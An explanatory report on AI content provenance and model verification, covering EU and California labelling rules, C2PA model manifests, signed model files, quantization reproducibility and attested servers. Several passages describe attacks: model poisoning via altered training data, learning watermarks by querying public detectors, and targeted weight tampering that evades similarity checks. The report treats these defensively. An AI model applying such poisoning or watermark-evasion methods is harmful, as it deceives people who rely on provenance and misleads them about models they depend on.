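Signatories must also provide a detector, generally free of charge. At present, someone with a suspicious picture has to try each company's detector in turn. By February 2027, signatories must make it possible to find the right one directly, for example through a common interface, a shared detector, or a public signal in the content that names the detector to use. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the results must also be easy for ordinary people to understand.

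However, Young and colleagues warn that attackers can learn how a watermark works by repeatedly querying a public detector. They advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before making a detector public. The legal deadlines have passed, so companies have to manage this risk while their detectors are in use.

The EU and California treat lost manifests differently. Signatories to the EU code promise, where feasible, to keep existing marks when someone feeds marked content into their AI systems, and to forbid users from deliberately removing them. This commitment does not cover a social platform that merely hosts the content. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a more general duty on companies to reduce systemic risks from deceptive AI content, and the Commission's election guidance names provenance as an important way to do so. California will directly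 require large platforms to detect provenance data, retain it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. If platforms comply, a 2027 repeat of the Post's test should have a very different result.

Young and colleagues make two criticisms of the Californian act. First, it requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible, but novices can remove visible marks and experts can remove hidden ones. Second, it defines the provenance data that platforms must show by reference to widely adopted specifications, which could include unsigned metadata. Platforms might then display forged information to comply with the law. The allowance for technical feasibility may make the first criticism less important in practice. The second seems more serious, since Instagram already relied on an unsigned field in the March audit.

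### Do the laws establish which model was used?

The required EU mark indicates whether AI generated or manipulated the content. Signatories may add more information, but the minimum mark does not identify the model. California also requires the system's version. If that rule applied to the patient's summary and the supplier told the truth, the version would identify the model that produced it. But a version name is only the provider's claim, and a supplier that secretly used a cheaper model could still sign the better model's name. Neither law requires technical evidence linking the output to particular weights.

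The rules on training also call for declarations. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The EU's separate code of practice for these models has a copyright chapter, which, Uuk reports, calls for signatories to publish information that lets rights holders identify the developer's web crawlers. A newspaper could use this information to block a crawler, but not to verify that the developer disclosed every crawler or that none of the newspaper's articles reached the training data by another route.

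Neither duty requires a signed record of the training run or a cryptographic proof about the data, so the school with the tutoring program would still have to trust what the maker says.

### Privacy

WITNESS warned in a report, which Indicator described in July 2026, that C2PA and similar technologies could be abused for surveillance even if they worked perfectly. A record of when and on which device someone filmed a protest could help a court establish what happened, but it could also help the police find the person who filmed it.

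One reply is that provenance does not require identity. Young and colleagues argue that lawmakers should treat privacy as a critical part of provenance rules, while recognizing that a name can be valuable when a person or organization deliberately includes it. The EU code encourages providers to leave privacy-sensitive information out of any richer metadata they choose to add. If such information is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, including it must comply with data protection law, and the code encourages providers to put it in a separate field. Google's Pixel phones use a new key for every photograph, so they can sign pictures without making them easy to link.

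These replies address what a well-designed product records, but a product can record more. Nikon's service identified the photographer in the signed record, which suits a news agency but could endanger an anonymous witness. If a picture also has a watermark that points to a stored manifest, someone who removes the attached manifest to protect herself may not realize that the picture still points to a copy in a company's database. Young and colleagues leave open whether companies should centralize these databases or keep them decentralized, and that choice will affect how many records a single court order or data breach could expose.

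People can also be harmed when their media has no provenance record. Young and colleagues expect that, as signed content becomes common, viewers may grow more skeptical of unsigned content, including footage of human rights abuses from people without access to the technology. They suggest that tools may then need to show explicitly when a file's origin cannot be established, and that viewers may need other evidence to judge the file.

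## How the media standard describes AI models and training data

A provider that must name its AI system in a hidden disclosure, as California requires, can already do so using C2PA's standard. The standard lets a signer record which model produced a picture, the prompt and settings used, the files that make up the model, and its training data. Much of this vocabulary dates from 2023, when C2PA added assertions for a file's type and location and then a way to hash whole collections of files. The newest part, an assertion specifically for AI models, was added in 2026.

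### The AI disclosure assertion

C2PA's white paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026) explains how to label AI content under version 2.4 of the standard. For a newly generated picture, the manifest must record when the picture was made, which software made it, and a code meaning that a trained model was involved. In the white paper's sample, the software is version 3.5 of "Fabrikam Text2Image", a fictional product. This identifies the product, but a company can change the model behind it without changing the product's name.

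A signer who wants to say more can add an AI disclosure assertion. It has these main fields:

| Field | Required? | Value in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Model type | Yes | "c2pa.types.model.huggingface.transformers" |
| Model name | No | "ExampleDiffusion v4" |
| Model identifier | No | A web address |
| Human oversight level | No | "prompt_guided" |
| Scientific domain | No | "cs.AI", "cs.CV" |

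C2PA describes the assertion as providing "full disclosure" of the models used, but the only required field is the type. The type in the table refers to Transformers, a software library that a great many models use. Google (2026) gives ONNX, a file format, and Flax, another software library, as examples in its own schema for the assertion. Another of the white paper's samples has "diffusion", a broad family of methods for generating images. Each of these values narrows down the model only slightly. C2PA recommends filling in the optional fields when the information is available.

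The supplier of the clinic's scan summaries could therefore complete the assertion without telling the patient anything useful. If the supplier also named the model, she could look up test results published under that name, but she would still be relying on the supplier's word, because C2PA defines an assertion as "a declaration about an asset" and the signature shows only who made the declaration.

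The supplier can't easily deny having made a signed declaration, so a clinic that discovered a cheaper model was producing the summaries would have good evidence for a contract dispute. But the clinic would have to discover the substitution by some other means.

The human oversight field has the same weakness. Its three values are "fully autonomous", "prompt guided" and "human validated". A patient might care more about whether a doctor checked the summary than about which model generated it, but "human validated" doesn't identify the person or what they checked.

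### Is there a hash of the weights?

In the white paper's samples, the hash beside the link to the AI disclosure covers the text of the disclosure, not the model, so a substituted disclosure can be detected. None of the samples of the assertion includes a hash of the model's weights, and neither does Google's schema, which Google says matches version 2.4.

A provider could put a hash of the model's weights in the model identifier or in the schema's space for extra metadata. However, a checking tool would have no standard instruction to compare that hash with anything, and the patient has no copy of the weights to compare it with.

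C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* allows a model to have its own manifest, which includes hashes of its files, and a signer can list that model as an ingredient of an output. The patient's software could then follow the link from the summary to the model's manifest and find the developer's signature and the hashes. This method is optional. It identifies the model more specifically than a name does, because a developer may release several versions under one name, each with a different hash.

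Such a link would also look more convincing than it is. An editing program that lists a photograph as an ingredient has the photograph and can check it. A server could similarly hash the weights as it loads them and link to the matching manifest, but the record doesn't show whether it did. If the supplier linked to the better model's manifest while running the cheaper model, every signature would still be valid. The link relies on the signing program to report accurately what the server loaded, much as Nikon's design relied on the camera to sign only its own pictures.

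### Recording the prompt and settings

A signer can also record what C2PA calls the generation recipe, which includes the prompt, any reference pictures, and settings such as the number of steps the generator took. Each goes into the manifest as an "input" ingredient. One sample records 50 steps and a random seed of 2847391052, the number the program uses to generate its random choices. If a reference picture has its own manifest, the signer must link to it so that a reader can follow that picture's history too.

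A record of the prompt, seed and settings used to make a picture could be more useful to a skeptical reader than the model's name, because it can be tested by running the named model again with the same inputs. A nearly identical picture would be good evidence that the record is accurate, but a different one would be harder to interpret, since a different GPU or software version might explain it. Anyone with a suitable computer can run this test if the model's weights are public; otherwise, only the provider and those it trusts can.

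The recipe may also reveal too much. C2PA warns that prompts can contain personal information and recommends getting the prompt author's consent before including them. The prompt for the patient's summary would presumably contain her original scan report, so the clinic would have a good reason to leave the prompt out of a file she might forward to an insurer.

Sometimes the signer and the company that ran the model are different. For example, an editing program may request a background image from an outside generator and receive a file with no manifest. The program can then itself label that ingredient as AI-generated. This label is probably reliable because the program requested the image, but the program has less basis for naming the exact model.

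### Which generators use the model fields?

The white paper's AI disclosure samples use invented companies and products, so they don't show which real generators fill in the model fields. Google's open-source library for C2PA manifests supports AI disclosure assertions (Google, 2026). This makes the assertions easier for developers to adopt, but it isn't evidence that Google's own image generators use them.

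That library, Google's *Credentio*, can read and write manifests in common picture, video and audio files, PDFs and Office documents. It can't yet handle plain text, although version 2.3 of the standard added a method for it. A clinic using the library could sign the patient's summary as a PDF but not as an ordinary text message. The library's list of formats includes none made for storing models.

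Even when a generator fills in the fields, viewers may never see them. Platforms have often failed to show the much simpler label that a picture is AI-generated.

### A manifest for a model

C2PA wrote its machine-learning guidance to deal with poisoning, in which an attacker changes the training data, the software or the finished model so that the model gives wrong answers. In one of C2PA's examples, a poisoned face-recognition system lets the attacker log in to a computer as someone else. If the developer signs the data, software and model, anyone who checks the signatures can detect changes made afterward.

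This protects an honest developer and its customers from a third party, but not the clinic or the school from a company that misdescribes its own product.

C2PA illustrates a model's manifest with a program that outlines brain tumors in scans. The program has one file for the model's structure and another for its weights. The manifest identifies the format and gives each file's location and hash. Larger models are often split into many files, and the developer can write a manifest for each file or one for all of them. The hashes in the example are placeholders, since C2PA prints the same one for the structure, the weights and the training data. The example therefore doesn't show how many developers publish such manifests for widely used models.

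A hospital that downloaded the tumor model could check the files against the manifest, just as a reader's software checks a picture. OpenSSF Model Signing, a separate project, offers a similar check for model files. Neither check shows that the model finds tumors accurately.

### Hashes of training data

If a training set is stored in one file, a developer can record it with a single hash. For a larger collection, C2PA recommends a list of locations and hashes. Its example divides the data into training, test and evaluation sets, each containing one video, but C2PA says that collections for language models may have trillions of items.

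The list may also need to include more than the files. A developer may train on only part of a collection, and an attacker can poison a model by changing how the data is divided or ordered for training. C2PA therefore recommends giving each division of the data its own record.

Matching hashes show that two people have the same data, but not what it contains. Suppose the tutoring company publishes a hash for each training file. If the school has an exact copy of one of those files, it can compute the hash and find it in the list, which would be strong evidence that the company had included the file. A missing hash would be much weaker evidence that the company had not used the school's data, because the company might have removed the pupils' names or combined thousands of messages into one file, and either change would produce a different hash.

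C2PA also suggests that analysts could use these records to establish that a developer had not cherry-picked its test data. The analysts would need the data itself, because they could not study its statistical properties from hashes. An auditor with confidential access to the data could still use the hashes to confirm that the developer had provided the same files it signed for earlier.

Connecting the data to the weights is harder. The C2PA white paper says an output's manifest can refer to the training set's hashes, and calls this a "verifiable, hash-bound association" between the two. But a checker can verify only that the list of hashes hasn't changed since it was signed, so the tutoring company could still leave the pupils' messages off it.

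C2PA also classifies training data inconsistently. The example in the machine-learning guidance lists the data as a "component" of the model, as if it were a clip in a longer video. The white paper uses "input", which seems more accurate. Until developers settle on one, a tool that searches for training data will have to look for both terms.

### Permission to train

Artists and publishers often want to state whether others may train on their work. Early versions of the standard had an assertion for this, but C2PA removed it in version 2.0, in January 2024. The assertion moved, along with identity information, to a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (C2PA, 2024). Model developers can also use it to forbid others from trying to copy their model by training on its outputs.

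DECORAIT, a research prototype from 2023, had already tried to build a larger system around such permissions. It was a decentralized registry where creators could opt in or out of AI training. It combined C2PA records with visual fingerprints and was also meant to help pay creators whose work was used to train a model. A cooperative developer can use such a registry to see which pictures to leave out, but a creator who suspects that a developer ignored it would need evidence from the training run itself.

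### Fine-tuned models and adapters

Many companies start with another developer's model and train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. In C2PA's guidance, the new model's manifest lists two ingredients, the base model and the additional data. If the tutoring company fine-tuned a public model on school lessons, its manifest would identify that model and the lessons. The school could then also check the base model's manifest. If someone later found a defect in the base model, the school would know that its tutoring program might have inherited it.

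Some developers leave the base model unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. LoRA is the most popular method for making one. The adapter works only with that base model, and users can attach or remove it. When it is attached, the output depends on the weights of both the model and the adapter, and C2PA describes two ways to record this.

A signer can treat the adapter as a fine-tuned model. The output's manifest then lists only the adapter as the model that produced it, and the adapter's manifest lists the base model and the training data. This keeps the record short, but the reader has to know that an adapter cannot run alone. The signer can also treat the base model and the adapter as separate models that produced the output together. This is clearer to readers unfamiliar with adapters, but the base model appears twice, once as a producer of the output and once as an ingredient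 of the adapter.

The clearer method treats the pair as an ensemble, meaning several models that work together, but C2PA acknowledges that it does not yet provide guidance on representing ensembles. Two companies could therefore record the same arrangement differently. The lack of guidance also affects services without adapters. For example, one model might write the patient's summary and another simplify the language, and a reader would want to know what each contributed.

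For models that go through several releases, C2PA recommends a manifest for each checkpoint, with the previous checkpoint and the training data listed as ingredients. Users could then trace two later versions back to the checkpoint they share. A developer that does not keep intermediate checkpoints, or does not plan to release versions based on them, need only sign the final model.

A record listing the data used to train one model checkpoint into the next is the standard's nearest equivalent to a photograph's edit history. Atlas, a research system for recording training runs, builds on the standard's format. However, comparing the two checkpoints would not reveal whether training on the listed data turned one into the other.

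### Evidence from the hardware

The model fields would be more credible if someone other than the supplier could vouch for the program that filled them in. A separate C2PA document describes how to do this with remote attestation, in which hardware signs a report of a machine's software. In one of its scenarios, a model that recognizes objects in pictures runs in an isolated part of a processor, and its signed results include evidence of that environment.

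In one method, implicit attestation, a trusted service certifies a program's signing key only after checking a hardware report, as with Google's Pixel 10 phones. Only that program, on that device, can then sign with the key. An ordinary signature is therefore evidence of which program made it, so this method needs no new assertion.

The other method, explicit attestation, puts the hardware's report in the manifest as an attestation assertion:

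1. The program prepares a draft of the claim with all the other assertions and computes its hash.
2. The hardware signs this hash together with measurements of the program that requested the signature.
3. The program adds the signed report to the manifest, completes the claim and signs it in the usual way.
4. A checking tool later removes the report from the claim, recomputes the hash of the draft, and compares it with the hash that the hardware signed.

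The draft is necessary because the hardware cannot sign a claim that already contains its own signature. The final signature covers the hardware's report, and the report can include the final signer's public key. If it does, nobody can replace either signature alone without detection. But someone could remove both and sign the file again without the hardware's evidence.

With this assertion, a patient who trusted the hardware's manufacturer would have evidence of which program handled her summary. That is more than a declared model name provides, but it doesn't make everything in the manifest reliable. C2PA notes that information a user types in is still "hearsay" to the program. The measurements might also cover only the program's code. If the program then loaded its weights from a disk, the report would cover the model only if the program hashed the weights and included the result.

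The attestation assertion is probably not part of the current standard. C2PA wrote the document for version 1.3, dated April 2023, and called it a proposal on which it wanted feedback. Version 2.3's list of standard assertions does not include it, and the C2PA version history, which begins in 2021, mentions neither its addition nor its removal, so it probably remained a separate proposal. Google's library for version 2.4 does not handle it either, but this is weak evidence because the library also omits some assertions that were standard in version 2.3.

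The machine-learning guidance still directs model developers to the attestation assertion. A supplier who followed that guidance could produce a valid manifest, because C2PA designed the assertion so that software unfamiliar with it can treat it like any other unrecognized entry. The patient's software would then accept the supplier's signature on the summary without checking the hardware's report.

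## Signed model files

C2PA's standard can cover model files, but several large developers use a simpler format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer lead the project and announced version 1.0 of its software in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). OMS addresses risks such as an attacker replacing a published model with a malicious one. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, argue that open models face several such risks and that attackers have already exploited some of them.

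### From many files to one signature

A downloaded language model is usually a folder. It contains the weights, often split across many large files, along with configuration files and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works with. A publisher could sign each file separately, but users would then have to run many checks, and the files could get out of step with one another. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends one signature for the whole folder. OMS software produces it as follows:

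1. It computes a hash of each file. It can process several files at once, and can split a very large file into pieces and hash each piece.
2. It writes every file's name and hash into a single list, in a standard form.
3. It signs the list, which is tiny compared with the weights.
4. It saves the list, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate small file.

The model's own files do not change, so the method works with any model format.

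For step 3, the publisher can use a private key kept on a computer or in a hardware device, with or without a certificate. If someone steals that key, they can sign malicious models in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free signing service for software, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a new key to that account. The software signs the list with this key and records the signature in Sigstore's public transparency log. The signature remains usable after the certificate expires, as with a time-stamped photograph.

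A thief who takes over the account can still sign files, but a publisher that monitors the log can notice a signature it did not make. However, Sigstore's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describes a monitoring tool as still under development. The log records who signed a file but not which website distributed it, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out.

To check a model, the downloader must know whose signature to expect, because anyone with an account can sign anything. The software confirms that the signature is valid and belongs to that signer. It then hashes the files on the downloader's disk and compares the hashes with the signed list, and any mismatch makes the check fail. CoSAI recommends checking immediately after the download and again just before loading the model, in case the files have changed in between.

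### Three copies of one model

Suppose the translation agency stops using its provider and decides to run a model on its own computers. The model has eight billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 16 GB in total. The agency could end up with any of these copies:

| Copy | Is the publisher's signature on the list valid? | Do the hashes match the list? | How does the model behave? |
|---|---|---|---|
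| The publisher's files | Yes | Yes | As published |
| The same files with one byte changed | Yes | No, one differs | Usually the same |
| A compressed copy | Yes | No | Almost the same |

One byte is half of one weight, so changing it would rarely visibly affect translations. Changing a byte in a configuration file might stop the model from loading. The check fails the same way in both cases.

The third copy was made by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Four bits allow only 16 codes for a weight. The software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale, and the model multiplies code by scale to recover an approximate weight. If the scale is 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.137 is stored as code 7 and recovered as 0.14. The agency's 16 GB file shrinks to between 4 and 5 GB. The translations may be nearly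 as good, but the file and its hash are entirely different.

A hash therefore identifies a file, not how the model behaves. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) found that even one compiler setting in the quantization software can change the compressed file. A setting that made the output identical on all the machines they tested worsened the model's ability to predict text by only 0.06%. The agency still shouldn't ignore a failed check, even if the translations look fine, because a malicious change could affect only a few chosen phrases.

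### Signing the compressed copy

Many people run compressed copies of models on their own computers, and someone other than the original developer usually makes these copies. That person can sign the compressed file, and the agency's check will then succeed. But the signature establishes only who published the copy. Liu and Tsai point out that someone who had tampered with the model could sign the result just as easily.

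To confirm that the copy came from the signed original, the agency would have to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. GGUF is a popular format for such copies. The original weights and any calibration data were available in 148 cases, but no repository recorded the compiler, processor type and related settings, which their test also required for repeating the compression. GGUF has no fields for these settings, so the format explains their absence as much as the publishers' choices do.

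Researchers can often reproduce the files anyway. For four of the repositories, the researchers could not reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format from the published information alone. After they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the recipe for how strongly to compress each part, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. This suggests that publishers could make many of these files reproducible by publishing a few more details.

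An easier test would accept any copy whose weights are close to those of an honest one. Liu and Tsai found that this could miss random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million numbers in the agency's model. The test missed a carefully targeted change altogether. They therefore recommend that whoever compresses a model sign a list of all the inputs, so that others can repeat the work and require an exact match. Sharif has proposed a signed record for compressed copies in an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body. Neither approach helps if the original weights were malicious, because an honest compression would reproduce the problem.

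### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalog's "Signed" badge also appears on its page for Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so for Llama 3.1 the signature establishes that NVIDIA published the files. Users have to trust NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta.

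Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) reports that the company signs all its Command models on Hugging Face. IBM signs all Granite 4.0 checkpoints there. It used Sigstore for Granite versions up to 4.2, but from version 5.0 it uses an ordinary certificate issued by DigiCert. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives separate instructions for the two methods and calls model signing an experimental feature.

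These companies account for a tiny part of Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry* (2023) counted signatures made with an earlier method, in which contributors sign their changes to a repository, and found them in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face did not reveal its users' public keys, so outsiders mostly had to rely on the site's own display to see whether a signature was valid. There seems to be no comparable count of OMS signatures on Hugging Face.

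Google has tried automatic signing in a prototype on Kaggle, its site for sharing data and models. Kaggle signed each model during upload under the uploader's account, then verified the signature and displayed the result (OpenSSF's *Case Study*, 2025). Most authors would never notice the extra step. However, if a model was altered before upload, the signature covers the altered version. CoSAI warns that a malicious insider could make such a change after training, and recommends signing models both when training ends and when they are published. Google (2025) would eventually like training software to sign and verify models without any work by the developer.

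There is less evidence that anyone checks the signatures. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure for the user. Red Hat, which sells business software, offers a tool, still in preview, that verifies a model before a program using it can start. Red Hat's approach is probably better, since the forged Nikon photographs kept passing partly because checking tools left the revocation check off by default.

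### Claims about training and servers

A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the publisher signed. CoSAI wants signatures also to cover claims about which process and inputs produced the model and about the model's properties, such as its score on a test. In each case, an identified party signs the claim, and the user decides whether to trust that party. If the claim is found to be false, the user can stop trusting the signer.

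That gives developers a reason to be accurate, but only if somebody can discover a false claim, which the school with the tutoring program could not. CoSAI acknowledges that signing alone does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But its claim that signing makes developers immune to claims of negligence goes too far, because a developer's signature on a defective model is good evidence that the developer is responsible for the defect.

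CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, publishers sign the files. At the second, signatures link each model to the models and data it came from. At the third, organizations can automatically test detailed claims against their own rules. OMS is mostly at the first level. Its documentation lists signed model cards as future work, and CoSAI does the same for signed records of how a model was made. CoSAI also considers alternatives for storing the list of hashes, including C2PA's manifest and the research system Atlas, but finds that they do more than a plain signature needs.

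The signature also doesn't prove what a server has loaded, so a company could publish a signed model and serve its customers a compressed copy. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) similarly criticizes current methods for checking the model's files but not the whole environment that runs them. It adds that there is no efficient way to bind records of the training data to the finished model.

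### When signature algorithms age

All these checks assume that nobody can forge a signature, so the mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026, might affect signed models as well as photographs. The companies named no algorithms and see no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

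Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to make the same move faster and asked them to build systems in which they can replace one algorithm with another (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

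Signatures that people will check years later are especially vulnerable. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which studies attacks on training data, notes that signed training records may have to serve as evidence of a model's history for a decade or more. Someone who learned in 2032 to forge today's signatures could sign a malicious model and date it 2026. Without independent evidence of the date, users could not tell the forgery from a genuine 2026 signature, so the break would also cast doubt on genuine signatures made years earlier. *Poisoned Acoustics* concludes that SHA-256, a widely used hash, would remain secure against quantum computers, but the December statement does not say whether the new weaknesses involve hashes.

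A publisher can prepare by adding a second, post-quantum signature to each new record and re-signing its old ones. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) finds that both take little storage and computation. With ML-DSA-65, a version of the NIST standard that C2PA plans to adopt, a signature takes up 3.3 KB and one processor core can make about 5,000 per second. At that rate, signing two million lists, roughly one for every model on Hugging Face, would take about seven minutes. Getting every publisher to do this in time would be harder, because they have to re-sign while the old signatures are still reliable, and a company that has closed cannot re-sign its records.

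OMS makes this change fairly easy in principle, because the signature is in a separate file and the format does not depend on one system of keys. A publisher could issue a new signature without changing the weights. The software does not support this yet, at least in the October 2025 version. Sigstore's documentation for that version mentions only elliptic-curve keys, which are not post-quantum, and hardware signing devices must use one of three types of elliptic-curve key. Sharif's draft also specifies an elliptic-curve signature.

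Cameras may take longer to switch to a new signing algorithm than model publishers, who can install new software. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The warning concerned government systems, but a camera whose signing chip cannot run a new algorithm would have the same problem.

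## Servers that prove what they run

A signature on a model's files can't show which files a server has loaded. Remote attestation gets closer because the evidence comes from the server's hardware, not only from its operator. Apple has used it since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone or Mac. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) credits Apple with being the first to tackle the privacy risk of cloud AI at scale on mobile devices.

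Apple's aim was privacy. A server has to read a request to answer it, and Apple wanted to guarantee that nobody else could read it, including its own staff. The clinic's supplier would instead use attestation to convince a patient that a particular model wrote her summary. In both cases, an outsider needs evidence of what a remote machine is running.

### How a phone chooses a server

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarize a long email, a task that Dittmar and colleagues found goes to PCC. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's overview of the system, describes the following sequence:

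1. Apple adds the measurements of each software release to a public transparency log. A measurement is a hash of the code. Apple also publishes the software itself so that researchers can examine it.
2. A server starts up. It can run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and a separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, prevents anyone from changing the approved list while the server is running.
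3. The server sends the phone a signed report of its measurements and a public key. The matching private key cannot leave the server.
4. The phone checks that Apple has certified the server and that the measurements match a release in the log.
5. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. Otherwise, it sends nothing.

The report must be tied to the key. Otherwise, an attacker could send a genuine server's report with their own key and read the email. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, based on a talk by Jonathan Mortensen, whose company sells a similar service, explains that the client encrypts its data only for a key tied to the software it has accepted.

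The log makes it hard for Apple to run a special version for a few people, because phones accept only listed releases and Apple can't remove an entry without detection. It doesn't prevent Apple from releasing bad software, and Apple allows itself up to 90 days after listing a release to publish the software. A phone could therefore send data to a release that no outsider has yet examined.

A server that signs a model's output plays the same role as a camera that signs its photographs, and it could sign material from elsewhere, as Nikon's camera did. PCC makes such interference harder by leaving out remote access and debugging tools, so administrators have no normal way to intervene while a server is working. If a supplier's server had the same restrictions and could sign only what its model produced, a signed summary would be much better evidence.

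The phone checks the server before revealing anything, whereas a reader checks a photograph after receiving it. This protects the person asking for the summary, but if she later forwards the summary to an insurer, the insurer needs evidence that stays with the text.

### Do the measurements include the weights?

Apple promises to publish "the measurements of all code running on PCC". It also promises to protect the integrity of model files as it does code, which should prevent anyone from altering the weights unnoticed. But Apple does not say in the overview that the log includes a hash of the weights or that phones check one. Apple's PCC security guide has a chapter on "cloud-distributed assets" that affect how a running server behaves, according to a contents list captured by ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' documents. Those assets may include models. Apple's published account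 therefore supports a claim about which software handles the email, but users still have to trust Apple about which weights that software loads.

The company's tools for outsiders have a similar limit. Researchers can run PCC's software on their own Macs, but with demonstration models, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Dittmar and colleagues had to judge from the real model's answers whether it had changed. They concluded that it stayed the same from December 2025 to early March 2026, despite the announcement of a new model in January. A public hash of the weights, checked by phones, would have been more direct evidence.

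Weights need special treatment because basic attestation covers what a machine loads when it starts, and a server usually reads the weights from disk afterward. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in trusted execution environments (enclaves), says its startup measurement includes the expected hash of the weights and the code that will check them. The weights arrive later, but the server can't read any that don't match the hash.

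Tinfoil's system checks each piece of the model file as the server reads it. If it checked the whole file only once, whoever controls the disk could swap the data after the check and before the model loads. The system divides the file into 4 KB blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes in groups of 128, and repeats this until it has a single 32-byte hash that depends on every block. A 140 GB model has about 35 million blocks, so four rounds of grouping are enough. The server can check one block without rereading the others.

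Storing the hashes adds about 0.8% to the file. The weights take about 80% longer to load from a fast disk, but they normally load only when the server starts, and the model then runs at full speed. Tinfoil puts the expected hash in a public configuration file and records each release's measurements in a transparency log.

This would answer the translation agency's question if its provider used a public model. The agency, or someone it trusted, could download the weights, compute the final hash and compare it with the one in the server's report. A provider that had switched to a compressed version would fail the check.

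### When the weights are secret

If the provider keeps its weights secret, the agency has nothing to compare the hash with, but it can still check whether the hash changes from month to month. If the translations get worse and the hash has not changed, the agency can rule out different weights and look for another cause, such as new instructions to the model. If the hash has changed, the agency knows that the weights are different but not whether they are smaller, worse or simply newer.

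The hash becomes more informative when someone with access to the weights publishes it alongside a finding. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), an enclave tests a secret model, for example on how well it resists malicious instructions, and certifies the score for that model's hash. The server that later runs the model uses open-source software, so outsiders can confirm that the server hashes the weights correctly. The patient in the clinic example would then learn the score of the model behind her summary, but nothing else about the model.

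*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a server that also ties the model's hash to each answer. The server hashes the weights, including those of any adapter, at startup and signs evidence linking the model, inputs, standing instructions and output. The insurer could check this evidence after receiving the summary. Including the standing instructions is useful because a supplier can use them to change a model's behavior considerably without changing its weights.

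### Attestation on graphics processors

Apple originally built PCC entirely on its own chips, but most large models run on Nvidia's GPUs. A GPU depends on an ordinary processor, so a checker needs evidence from both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. An Intel processor isolates the software in encrypted memory and reports measurements of it, while the GPU starts in a protected mode and supplies its own report. The connection between them is encrypted, and the GPU releases the keys only after the reports pass verification.

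The GPU's report contains little information about the model. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the report can confirm that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia Hopper chip running in protected mode. In Cohere's instructions for checking a deployment of its software, the GPU fields establish that the hardware is genuine and its firmware verified. The Intel fields cover the operating system and can include the software that runs the model and its configuration. A hash of the weights therefore has to come from that software, as in Tinfoil's design.

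Cohere's instructions also treat outdated Intel firmware as a warning, not a failure. Cohere says such firmware can be acceptable, depending on the known security problems, but recommends reviewing it for sensitive work. That is practical for a customer with a security team. A patient's phone would need a firm rule, because she might ignore the warning, much as some software ignored Nikon's revoked certificates.

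Attested inference on GPUs now adds fairly little overhead. In 2024, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* reported almost no loss of speed for a model with 70 billion weights on Nvidia's H100, and larger losses on the newer H200. In a 2026 post on Tinfoil's blog, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma put the overhead at about 5–7% for ordinary use. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that a larger model can reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection is on, so a busy service may need more machines than the average slowdown suggests.

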